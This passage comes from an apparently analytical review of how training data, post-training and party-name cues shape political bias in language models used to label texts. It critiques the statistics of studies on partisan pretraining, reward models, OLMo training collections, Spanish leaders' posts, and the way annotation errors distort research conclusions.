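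Overall scores for hate speech barely differ. For misinformation, training on right-leaning text lowered scores by two to three points. The differences between targeted groups are small but mostly follow a political pattern. On average, the left-leaning versions scored about 1.5 points higher on hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning versions scored about 0.9 points higher on hate speech against white people and Christians. Feng and colleagues also report an advantage for right-leaning versions on hate speech against men, but only the one trained on news had it. The one trained on Reddit posts scored lowest of all four versions.

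When detecting misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and missed more misinformation from left-leaning ones such as CNN and the *New York Times*. The right-leaning versions did the opposite. For example, both left-leaning versions accepted a text in which Bernie Sanders complains about water rates in Flint, Michigan, which the dataset marks as false, while both right-leaning versions rejected it. The right-leaning versions accepted a text about Donald Trump's claims of record crime, and the left-leaning versions rejected it. The original RoBERTa labelled both texts correctly, so the partisan training text introduced both kinds of mistake.

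The scores for individual outlets may be based on very few articles. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 96.30 on *National Review* and 82.35 on the *Washington Times*. If these are simple percentages, they match 26 correct labels out of 27 and 14 out of 17, and a single article would change the score by about four to six points.

This is still the most direct evidence in the report so far that an annotator can inherit political bias from its training text. The versions differed only in the partisan text they were trained on, the tasks had reference answers, and the errors varied with the politics of that text. It is less clear what the models learned. Left-leaning forums may discuss racism more, so a model trained on them may recognise more racist expressions. A right-leaning version could then miss an insult because it lacks that knowledge, not because it has absorbed hostility.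 The experiment also doesn't measure a cue effect, because Feng and colleagues did not attribute the same text to different sources.

The effect could be larger or smaller in current annotator models. RoBERTa learned one of its hate-speech tasks from about 77,000 labelled examples, whereas a current model usually gets a codebook in the prompt. Because the current model has less training on the task, associations from pretraining may matter more. But current models learn from far more text, so one partisan collection should influence them less, and post-training may correct some of what they learned.

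### The same idea with larger models

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, repeated the first half of this design with a larger model, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They gave each copy of the model extra pretraining on one of three Chinese collections: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or general web text. They then gave every copy the same English-language post-training. According to the project's website, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, the baseline was a Llama 2 model with post-training but no extra pretraining.

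The team asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese and checked whether its answer was more favourable to the government than the baseline's. If the extra text had no effect, this would happen about half the time. It happened almost 80% of the time after training on only 6,400 scripted articles. All three collections made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the largest effect. The subject matter is unlikely to explain the difference, because the other state news covered the same topics and dates. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the baseline model and the copy trained on web text answered yes, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

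In this experiment, the effect survived post-training, which fills one gap left by Feng and colleagues. The study's supplement includes a replication with Llama 3.1. However, Llama 2's earlier training data contained little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles probably had an unusually large influence. The team also measured only the model's own answers, which may not affect how it labels a text.

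Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran a modern counterpart to the hate-speech half of Feng's study, but changed the prompt instead of the training. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, they told eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models to adopt a political role and then had them label hate speech against the same ten groups. The roles greatly changed the models' Political Compass scores. One Gemma model's economic score went from −2.73 without a role to 6.94 as a free-market supporter and −7.42 as a Marxist. In hate-speech detection, the average probability of "hate" varied across roles and their wording with a standard deviation of at most 0.13. Debevc and colleagues consider this modest, though on a scale from 0 to 1 it could noticeably change how much text a moderator removes.

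That figure combines all ten targeted groups. If a role made a model stricter about hate against one group and more lenient about hate against another, the two changes could cancel out. We therefore can't tell from this study whether Feng's pattern persists in newer models. A model asked to play a conservative may also behave differently from one trained on conservative text.

Debevc and colleagues also tested the labelling of sentiment towards 30 political topics. Left-wing and right-wing roles lowered accuracy by about 10 and 11 percentage points respectively, while a centrist role lowered it by less than three. The similar drop on both sides is a reason not to infer a model's labelling errors from its score on a political questionnaire.

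### Exchanging the instruction data

Experiments that add text to pretraining show that pretraining can cause a bias, but they don't measure how much it matters compared with post-training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the two stages by swapping the instruction data of two models. They tested for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. In the test for anchoring, a model decides what percentage of a resource to allocate. A second version of the question first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. If the model picks a higher percentage in the second version than in the first, its bias score is positive, on a scale from −1 to 1.

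The team first measured how much the biases varied by chance. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a starting number called a seed. The team trained the same base model on the same instructions three times with different seeds. Some biases were stable, but others nearly disappeared with one seed and were strong with another, so a difference between two single training runs could be due to chance rather than the data. Even averaged over three seeds, the bias scores correlated only moderately with those of the developers' own finished models, at 0.49 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

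For the second step, the team used OLMo-7B, whose developers had trained it on an instruction dataset called Tulu-2, and T5-11B, which normally goes with a dataset called Flan. They trained each model on both datasets, with three seeds for each of the four combinations. This makes it possible to separate the causes:

- two OLMo models with different instruction data show the effect of that data
- an OLMo and a T5 model with the same instruction data show the effect of pretraining
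- two models that differ only in their seed show the effect of chance.

The team then treated each model's 32 scores as a profile and checked which profiles were most alike. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping separates the profiles and has a maximum of 1. It was 0.104 for grouping by pretraining, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. With more detailed profiles, an algorithm given no information about the models' training sorted them by pretraining with two exceptions. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on two shared instruction datasets.

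Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. Their ranking of the two causes is convincing, but the silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and profiles from different base models were only about 12% further apart than profiles from the same one. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here covers those differences as well as the training text. To save computing power, the team trained only a small set of added parameters and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have weakened the effect of the instructions. The Llama 2 and Mistral models had full training, which makes this weakening less of a concern.

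None of the 32 biases is a preference for a political party. Developers probably pay more attention to political answers than to anchoring when they choose examples for post-training, so pretraining could be the main source of cognitive biases and post-training the main source of political ones.

### Does the political lean come from post-training?

Post-training, which turns a pretrained base model into an assistant, appears to have a large effect on a model's politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and assistant versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on policy questions from two large surveys of American voters. On the 2022 survey's scale, strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about 4. All three assistants scored around −2.75, which put Qwen 3.4 points to the left of its base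 version, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. Llama moved least because its base version already stood between weak and strong Democrats. On the 2024 survey, the assistants were 1.6 to 3.0 points to the left of their base versions.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the political lean does not come mainly from pretraining, and that post-training introduces it or greatly strengthens it. Results for another bias, the tendency to judge arguments valid because their conclusions are believable, show how post-training can strengthen an existing difference. T5's score for this bias rose from −0.03 before instruction training to 0.50 afterwards, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most T5 models still had positive scores and most OLMo models negative ones. Instruction training had brought out a difference that was barely visible in the base models,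 but pretraining had largely determined its direction. A comparison of only the base and finished versions would have wrongly suggested that the instruction data determined it. Political associations could behave in the same way.

A base model can also score near the centre because it answers badly. Debevc and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 3 model had a centrist score, but its answers to individual statements leaned left no more often than chance. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) likewise found that base models scored near zero on average and shifted left after instruction training, but the base scores were very uncertain because the models answered poorly. Aldahoul and colleagues checked for this problem by reversing the order of the options. Three base models gave the same answer in both orders to more than 85% of the questions, so they were not simply choosing by position.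 A fourth, Mistral Nemo, always chose the first option, and the team excluded it.

The effect of post-training may also depend on the model and the test. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) put survey answers from real people in the prompt as examples. Instruction training raised the average size of the bias score from 12.8 to 28.7 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the score for the 70-billion version stayed at about 9. OLMo's score fell from 50.8 to 46.0, but the base version's score is hard to interpret because it answered "no" to every question.

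### Training for truthfulness

Post-training could create a political lean through the reward model, a separate model that scores possible answers. Developers use these scores to train the assistant. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three public reward models trained on human preferences. They compared the models' scores on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with both statements in a pair on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

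People's preferences could explain that result. To try to remove their influence, the team trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained base models of three sizes on each of four datasets of scientific, encyclopaedic and everyday facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still preferred the left-leaning statements, and the larger models usually had a stronger preference.

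Political material in the factual datasets is unlikely to explain the political pattern, because the team found very little and removed it before training. They also tested whether style could explain it, since false statements and right-leaning ones might both contain more negations, for example. They trained a very simple model that could use only short sequences of words. It reproduced the pattern for the everyday facts, which GPT-4 and Gemini had generated, but not for the other three datasets.

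The preference also varied by topic. The reward models trained on facts favoured the left-leaning side on climate change, renewable energy and, most strongly, labour unions. They favoured the right-leaning side on the death penalty and, more weakly, on taxes. These two reversals would be surprising if training on facts had taught the models a general preference for left-leaning positions.

On some topics, knowledge of facts could reasonably affect the score. A statement that denies climate change conflicts with the facts in a science dataset, so a model that scores truth should mark it down. But scientific facts can't settle whether the death penalty is right, because that is a question of values. The scores might also differ because GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote the statements for both sides, made one side's more convincing. *Only a Little to the Left* found a large political bias in a version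 of that model.

If neither style nor the test statements explain the preference, pretraining must be involved. Training on facts about chemistry can make a model favour a statement about labour unions only if the model already connects the two, and it could have learned that connection only in pretraining. Fulay and colleagues suggest this for politicised topics but did not identify the source of the bias. The later comparisons of base models and assistants confirm that models often move left during post-training, but they measure the combined effect of every step, so they cannot show whether reward models are responsible.

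### Training data or guardrails?

Post-training can also include deliberate restrictions on political answers. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) distinguishes between bias that comes from the training data and bias that comes from guardrails, the rules a developer adds to control a model's answers. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* similarly distinguishes between biases inherited from society and restrictions required by a government.

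Chang and colleagues had DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral rate six world leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models, but rated Emmanuel Macron even higher. It also rated Xi higher when asked in Chinese. The team took the favourable ratings of Western leaders and the difference between languages as signs that the training data had influenced the ratings, since news in each language portrays Xi differently.

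To study guardrails, the team read the reasoning that DeepSeek writes before its answer. When asked about Xi, DeepSeek wrote that this was "a highly sensitive topic involving current heads of state" and that it should avoid commenting on his domestic policies. Its final answer then praised his leadership. In another test, the team told DeepSeek how favourably to view each leader and asked whether it agreed with false stories about them. The assigned view usually affected its agreement with hostile stories, but made almost no difference for Xi, which the team attributes to censorship. The assigned view also made almost no difference for Macron, whom a Chinese censor has little reason to protect. The false story about Macron concerned his wife's gender, so a general rule against offensive content may have affected that result.

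These clues are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes a model's training. A developer can include different restrictions for different languages, so a higher rating in Chinese could come from a guardrail. Cautious reasoning could come from the data, because a model trained on many careful Chinese articles about Xi may reproduce their caution. The Llama 2 experiment shows how hard it is to distinguish these causes using only a model's answers. After extra pretraining on scripted news, the model denied that China is an autocracy, although its post-training was in English and the same as for the other copies. DeepSeek Reasoner's low ratings for statements supporting Taiwan's independence could also have come from its pretraining data, a guardrail or both. To find out, researchers would need to give copies of its base model different post-training and compare their ratings.

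## Political leanings in training data and in model judgments

Feng and colleagues showed that adding partisan text to a model's training can change its political leanings and the labels it assigns. Such experiments don't show what developers' own training text contains, or whether finished models get their leanings from it. Most companies don't publish their training text, but researchers can study the few collections that are public, or check whether a finished model's answers match the period its training text came from.

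### Left and right in public training collections

Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of OLMo 2, whose developers published all of it. They used Llama 3.3 to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and non-political documents counted as neutral.

| OLMo 2 training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
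|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Late pretraining, on more carefully filtered text | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Post-training on instructions | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Post-training on preferences | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

Political text was roughly three times as common in pretraining as in post-training, and the main pretraining collection was about 16,000 times the size of the instruction data. In a 2026 revision of the study, which covers OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, left-leaning documents again outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by a factor of about 1.7 to 6.3.

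Left- and right-leaning text also came from different kinds of sources. In OLMo 2's pretraining data, the largest sources of left-leaning text included *The Guardian* and HuffPost, while more of the right-leaning text came from blogs and online communities such as FreeRepublic. In the filtered collection, the right-leaning text was almost entirely blog posts, and its sources included a creationist institute and Conservapedia. Training on this material would expose a model to more text from the right's fringe than from its established newspapers.

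### Language models as judges of training text

Using a language model to label the documents makes the measurement partly circular, because the labelling model learned from much the same web text as the models under study. If it learned from that text to treat mildly left-wing views as neutral, its labels will understate the lean that the researchers want to measure.

The validation results fit this worry. For the revision, the team used Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, and tested them on news articles that people had labelled. Qwen identified 73% of the right-leaning articles but only 51% of the left-leaning ones, and Gemma identified 68% and 50%. Both labelled most of the missed articles neutral. At Qwen's rates, 300 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning documents would be counted as 152 and 73, reducing the left-to-right ratio from 3.0 to 2.1. The team counted a document as partisan if either model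 did, which recovers some of the missed ones, but the reported ratios may still be too low.

Mistakes on neutral documents could raise or lower the ratios. Qwen gave about 10% of the neutral news articles a partisan label. Its error rate is probably far lower on training data, where many neutral documents concern things like Python code or arithmetic. But the OLMo 2 pretraining sample has so many neutral documents that mislabelling even 1% of them would create about 2,800 false partisan documents, compared with the 4,644 that the model labelled right-leaning. The revised prompt may also have inflated the left-leaning count, because it lists "estate tax" as a left-wing term although that is the tax's legal name.

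The ratio of left to right depends partly on which model does the labelling, because different models make different mistakes. Hagendorff's *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that GPT-4 skewed slightly left compared with people when it classified news sources. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024), Llama 2-Chat placed every model's output, particularly its own, further to the right than the other judges did. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) also reports that people and models differ systematically in how they judge the slant of news articles.

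Ceron and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by counting documents from 94 news outlets whose leaning they knew from human labels. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86% of these documents in the three collections they could check. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning, so the result would be much the same if every outlet had contributed equally. They also describe the check inconsistently, both as a count of all documents and as a count restricted to those the classifier had marked left or right. With that restriction, the result would still depend on the classifier.

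### Eight issues and a correlation of 0.88

The team then tested whether the models take the same positions as their training text on eight policy issues. For the text, the score on each issue is

stance = (documents in support − documents opposed) ÷ (documents in support + documents opposed)

The models responded to many different wordings of 239 statements from European voting advice websites, and each model's balance of agreement and disagreement gave it a score similar in kind to its training data's. The correlation between the models' scores and those of their training data averaged 0.88 over seven comparisons.

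Each comparison has only eight points, one for each issue. The usual way to find the margin of error is to convert the correlation r to another scale:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

For r = 0.88 and n = 8, z is 1.38 with a standard error of 0.45. Converted back to correlations, the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be moderate or nearly perfect. Falcon 2 has the same correlation and interval. Pythia's correlation is 0.66, which is not statistically significant. Averaging the seven comparisons adds little information because they all use the same eight issues. The issues also overlap, since agreeing that air traffic should be taxed more heavily counts both for environmental protection and against liberal economic policy.

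A larger problem is that the study codes support for four of the issues as left-wing and support for the other four as right-wing. The table gives the stances of RefinedWeb (part of Falcon 2's training data) and the Pile (Pythia's training data), calculated from the study's document counts. The last column shows an imaginary model that takes the left-wing side equally strongly on every issue.

| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile | Imaginary model |
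|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 | +1 |
| Liberal society | 0.52 | 0.51 | +1 |
| Expanded welfare state | 0.36 | 0.37 | +1 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.21 | 0.17 | +1 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 | −1 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.41 | −0.47 | −1 |
| Liberal economic policy | −0.49 | −0.47 | −1 |

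The imaginary model correlates at 0.91 with RefinedWeb and 0.90 with the Pile, although it does not distinguish between left-wing causes. The real models had no higher correlations. A correlation of 0.88 may therefore reflect little more than a left lean in both the training text and the models.

A more demanding test would check whether the models lean furthest left on the same issues as the text, after reversing the scores on the four right-wing policies so that a positive number always means left. For RefinedWeb, the lean should be strongest on the environment and weakest on migration. The OLMo 2 results contain at least one mismatch, since the pretraining text had no clear stance on open foreign policy but the base model supported it.

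The collections are also too similar to separate their effects. The stances of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. If Falcon 2's stances correlate at 0.88 with RefinedWeb's, they must correlate at between 0.84 and 0.91 with the Pile's, even though the Pile is not among Falcon 2's listed training data. Almost any large collection of web text would match the model about as well as its own training data does. This similarity also means that stances in the data can hardly explain why Pythia's correlation is lower than Falcon's.

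Ceron and colleagues nevertheless suggest that political biases form in pretraining, because the correlation was already 0.89 for OLMo 2's base model and rose only slightly after that. But the same results could also suggest that the biases form later, since after instruction training OLMo 2 matched its instruction data (0.94) better than its pretraining data (0.84), though the difference means little with only eight data points. Hagendorff argues that aligning a model with human values makes a left-wing lean inevitable, and *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* found that base models were neutral. Ceron and colleagues attribute their base model's weaker stances to inconsistent answers, but concede that they can't distinguish stronger opinions from more consistent ones with their method.

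A model's political leaning may also depend on factors other than the balance of its training text. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) tested models with a German voting advice tool and found that larger models leaned further left. The language of the questions also affected the answers.

### Thirty-two court cases

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, made a similar comparison with 32 data points instead of eight. They searched public training collections for documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases and had Llama 3 70B score how far each document supported the Court's decision. They also asked eight models for their views of the cases. The views of two post-trained versions of OLMo correlated at 0.57 and 0.63 with the scores for documents in Dolma, OLMo's pretraining data. The 95% interval for the higher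 correlation is about 0.36 to 0.80.

This correlation is weaker than 0.88, but it is better evidence of a link with the training data. In the study's tables, the Dolma documents supported the Court's liberal and conservative decisions about equally, averaging around 3.4 out of 5 for both. A model that took the left-wing side every time would therefore show almost no correlation with the documents, so OLMo's views must have followed them in some more specific way than a general lean to the left.

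That still doesn't show that OLMo learned its views from Dolma. GPT-4o's views also correlated with Dolma and two other collections, which resemble one another, and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's training data. The measurement is circular here too, most obviously for Llama 3 70B, which labelled the documents and was one of the eight models tested. Its labels had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's, compared with 0.76 between two people on a smaller sample.

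Both studies measured opinions, which differ from expectations about a party. Training data full of left-wing opinion may still describe the Greens and the Freedom Party accurately, and an annotator who sees a party's name needs that description.

### Three Spanish leaders

*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, the experiment with simulated voters, concerns expectations about named politicians. The team took 1,075 posts that the three leaders had published between April 2022 and October 2026 and removed the leaders' and parties' names. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b then judged each post, both unsigned and under each of the three names, while playing 300 different personas. Support counted as +1, a neutral response as 0 and rejection as −1.

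Including Sánchez's or Feijóo's name lowered the average response by 0.10 compared with giving no name, and including Abascal's lowered it by 0.19. Between 65% and 70% of responses stayed the same.

Personas differed widely around these averages. Their descriptions covered biography and values but not ideology, so the team separately asked the model where it would place each persona on Spain's left-right scale. The table shows the effect of each name and, in brackets, the average rating from 1 to 10 that real respondents with the same leaning gave that leader. The ratings come from 48 monthly surveys by the CIS, Spain's public polling institute.

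| Leaning | Sánchez | Feijóo | Abascal | Surveys with the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.05 (6.2) | −0.12 (2.8) | −0.29 (1.4) | 48 of 48 |
| Centre | −0.12 (3.2) | −0.12 (4.3) | −0.20 (2.8) | 39 of 48 |
| Right | −0.13 (2.3) | −0.05 (5.8) | −0.07 (5.4) | 32 of 48 |

Before the experiment, the team checked that the model knew the three leaders. It recognised all of them and gave the correct party every time. On a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right), its median placements were 3 for Sánchez, 8 for Feijóo and 9 for Abascal. It never recognised two invented names or a meaningless code. The leaders' names therefore brought the model's knowledge of their politics into its judgments.

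Part of the penalty may come from implausible pairings of name and post. The effect was smallest when the name was the true author's (−0.07 to −0.09, depending on how the team described the personas). It was largest when a keyword check flagged the attribution as implausible (−0.15 to −0.23), for example when Sánchez appeared to attack his own government. But the groups contain different posts, so their content could also explain the difference.

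### A ranking that fits the past

The model's training data ends in June 2024. In all 23 surveys up to that month, left-wing, centrist and right-wing respondents each ranked the leaders in the same order as the corresponding personas. Right-wing respondents' rankings continued to match until December 2024, but matched in only 4 of the next 20 surveys. In 16 of those 20, they rated Abascal above Feijóo on average, while the right-wing personas still responded slightly better to Feijóo's name. Centrists' rankings matched in 11 of the last 20 surveys.

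An out-of-date prior points to training data as its source. The prompt contained nothing about the leaders' current popularity, and the posts can't explain the ranking because every post appeared under every name. The remaining likely source is knowledge the model acquired in training, which stops in mid-2024. This check doesn't require access to the training text, so it is useful for models whose developers keep their data secret.

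The Spanish evidence is suggestive, but the team says it can't show that the training cutoff is the reason. Any fixed ranking fits some years better than others. Elbouanani and colleagues found that models tend to give far-right politicians less favourable labels, and a constant bias against Abascal, perhaps from post-training, would also have matched the surveys until his ratings rose. Comparing similar models with different cutoffs would help, because if right-wing personas preferred Abascal only in models with later training data, a constant bias could not explain the difference.

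The ranking also rests on small differences. For centrist personas, the gap between Sánchez and Feijóo was only 0.002, which could easily be chance, so their match with the surveys means little. For right-wing personas, the gap between Feijóo and Abascal was 0.023, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.040.

The right-wing groups are not quite comparable either. About 24% of the right-wing respondents placed themselves at 10, the far end of the scale, but only 6% of the right-wing personas were at 10. Most of those personas were at 8, and in 38 of the 48 surveys, respondents at 8 ranked the leaders in the same order as the personas did. Some of the apparent ageing of the model's knowledge may therefore come from comparing moderate personas with more radical voters.

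The penalties of 0.10 and 0.19 do not estimate labelling error, because the personas are not annotators. A model playing a left-wing voter may be playing the role well when it rejects a post because Abascal's name is on it, but an annotator who changes the meaning of a clear sentence for the same reason has made a mistake. The penalties also come from a single model, and the personas are not Spanish citizens. Most of their profiles do not describe Spaniards.

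A prior can go out of date in annotation too. Suppose a party took the positive side on immigration in four out of five statements until 2024, and has been evenly divided since. A model that learned the old record shifts its answer on an evenly worded statement 30 points toward positive when it sees the party's name. The whole shift is warranted if the statement comes from a 2022 manifesto, but the same shift is all excess if it comes from a 2026 one.

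## Label errors that depend on party, and their correction

Suppose a researcher uses a language model to label 10,000 statements from each of two parties, and 40% of each party's statements are positive towards immigration. The prompt includes the party names. The model labels 54% of party A's statements positive and 24% of party B's, so the researcher finds a 30-point gap between two parties that don't differ. The errors of 14 and 16 points are about as large as the shifts that the Green and Freedom Party names caused in language models' labels for the Austrian statements.

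The model's accuracy would not reveal the problem. If all its mistakes go in the direction of each party's reputation, it is right on 86% of party A's statements and 84% of party B's, or 85% overall. Another annotator might also be right 85% of the time but make its mistakes at random, whatever the party. In every hundred statements, it would correctly label 34 of the 40 positive ones and wrongly add 9 of the other 60. It would report 43% for both parties and a gap of zero. What matters is how the errors differ between the parties:

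reported gap = true gap + (net error for party A − net error for party B)

The net error is the share of texts wrongly labelled positive minus the share wrongly labelled negative. Random errors still shrink real differences between parties. If the true shares were 60% and 40%, the second annotator would report 57% and 43%, but it would not report a gap between parties whose true shares were equal.

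Labelling more texts makes the false gap of 30 points look more certain, because it shrinks the usual margin of error. With 10,000 statements per party, that margin is only 1.3 points.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a similar case with 10,000 medical records and a drug whose true effect on side effects was 1.0 in logit units. An annotator with 85% accuracy and random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two others were about 94% accurate, but one missed side effects mainly in patients who took the drug, which gave an estimate of 0.37, and the other missed them mainly in patients who did not, which gave 1.43. Both estimates were further from the true effect than the less accurate annotator's, though the second was only slightly further, and they erred in opposite directions.

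The same can happen with real data. Yang and Wang replaced the human labels in a published study of Russian state television with labels from language models. The study had found that the news tended to credit officials with good economic news. Labels from some models reproduced this finding, while labels from others suggested that the news tended to blame officials for bad news. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that a researcher who switches models mid-project may reverse the conclusion without noticing, because some models are too lenient and others choose "neutral" too often.

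### How often do label errors change a conclusion?

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies. They had 18 models label the texts using several prompts per task, for a total of 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference where the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

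With the best models, the risk of a wrong conclusion was about 31%. This figure is an average of two error rates:

risk = (false positives + missed differences + reversed differences) ÷ 2

The false positive rate is a share of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, and the other two error rates are shares of the hypotheses with one. For GPT-4o, the three rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%. Averaging the first rate with the sum of the other two gives a risk of 31.2%. This average assumes that half of the tested differences are real, so it is not an estimate of how many published findings are wrong. Labels assigned at random had a risk of 53%.

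Some of these wrong conclusions are minor, since a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a missed difference. The false-positive rate approached 70% where the difference in the human labels had just missed significance. But errors were also common far from the significance threshold. Even when GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by about 40% on average.

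The figures may also understate the problem for party cues. Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which human annotators disagreed. This gave them cleaner reference labels but probably removed many vague statements, whose labels a party name influences most. Researchers studying manifestos have to label those statements too.

The study makes a stronger claim about deliberate manipulation. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. This high rate is less surprising given that there were about 90 combinations per task. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would give a false positive 99% of the time. The finding is a good reason to choose the model and prompt before seeing the results, but it has little bearing on an honest researcher who uses one combination.

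### Model choice, prompt choice and newer models

In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) found no prompt that works well in general, though political scientists often look for one. They tested six models with downloadable weights on four political tasks, using texts such as parliamentary speeches and newspaper excerpts. They varied model size, whether the prompt included labelled examples, and whether it told the model to play a role or reason step by step.

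The effect of each choice depended heavily on the others. Role-playing and step-by-step reasoning sometimes improved the labels and sometimes made them worse, and medium-sized models often did as well as larger ones from the same family. The best model also varied by task. A prompt's success in one project is therefore weak evidence that it will work with a different model or codebook. McLaren and colleagues recommend comparing the options on human-coded texts, finalizing the instructions, and then testing the chosen combination on texts not used to choose it. Their scores measure performance on each task, so a prompt with a high score could still produce errors that favour one party.

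The best models in Baumann and colleagues' study belong to the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues found that models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with political science students about as well as the students agreed with each other. Fewer mistakes lower the maximum size of a false gap between parties, which can't exceed the sum of the model's error rates on each party's statements. If a model is right on 95% of each party's statements, the false gap is at most 10 percentage points. That would still be larger than many real differences between parties, and the agreement scores don't show how the remaining errors are divided between the parties.

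Newer models can still disagree enough to change a result. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three frontier models rate the same job tasks with the same instructions, to measure how exposed occupations are to AI. One model's average rating was 3.6 times another's. In an analysis by county, the estimated effect was negative and significant with one model's ratings, but positive and not significant with another's. The ratings concern jobs, so they aren't evidence of how current models treat political parties, but they do show that a recent model's labels still need to be checked.

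### When models exaggerate a real relationship

Errors can depend on the content of a text as well as on the name of its author. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, by Upasana Chatterjee, examines news articles that experts at AllSides had labelled left, centre or right. Chatterjee used Llama 3.3 to measure each article's sentiment towards topics such as Donald Trump or healthcare, then estimated how much a more positive sentiment towards one topic moves the ideology label to the right, after accounting for which topics the article covers. Chatterjee made this estimate separately for labels from the experts, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o mini and a version of GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on 2,000 labelled articles.

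The table gives the results for the six topics that had a significant effect with all four sets of labels. Left counts as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2, and each figure is the change for an increase of one standard deviation in sentiment.

| Topic | Experts | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | +0.043 | +0.086 | +0.045 | +0.106 |
| Republican Party | +0.037 | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.050 |
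| Healthcare | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.031 | −0.042 |
| Barack Obama | −0.038 | −0.049 | −0.038 | −0.057 |
| Hillary Clinton | −0.044 | −0.060 | −0.048 | −0.063 |
| Democratic Party | −0.046 | −0.054 | −0.047 | −0.051 |

Chatterjee concludes that models without fine-tuning inflate the effects two- to threefold. Among these topics, only the figures for Trump support this, where the effect is 2.0 times the experts' for GPT-4o mini and 2.5 times for Llama. On the other five topics, the models' effects are about 1.1 to 1.5 times the experts'. Fine-tuning brought nearly all the effects close to the expert figures, which is partly to be expected from a model trained on AllSides labels.

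The workshop version of the same study, published in July 2026, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about fine-tuning. It analysed 1,265 articles and grouped the topics. The fine-tuned model's labels showed significant effects for three groups, while the expert labels showed none. Chatterjee took this as a sign that fine-tuning had taught the model to infer ideology from sentiment, a shortcut the experts did not use.

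The version with the table is later and more convincing. It covers 9,830 articles, whereas the workshop version mentions that the dataset had grown since submission but leaves out the new results. In the workshop version, the effect for foreign affairs and climate was −0.013 with the fine-tuned model's labels and −0.014 with the experts'. Only the first was statistically significant, but the two effects were nearly the same size. For social issues and the Trump presidency, the fine-tuned model's effect had the opposite sign from the experts', but some groups contained as few as 21 articles.

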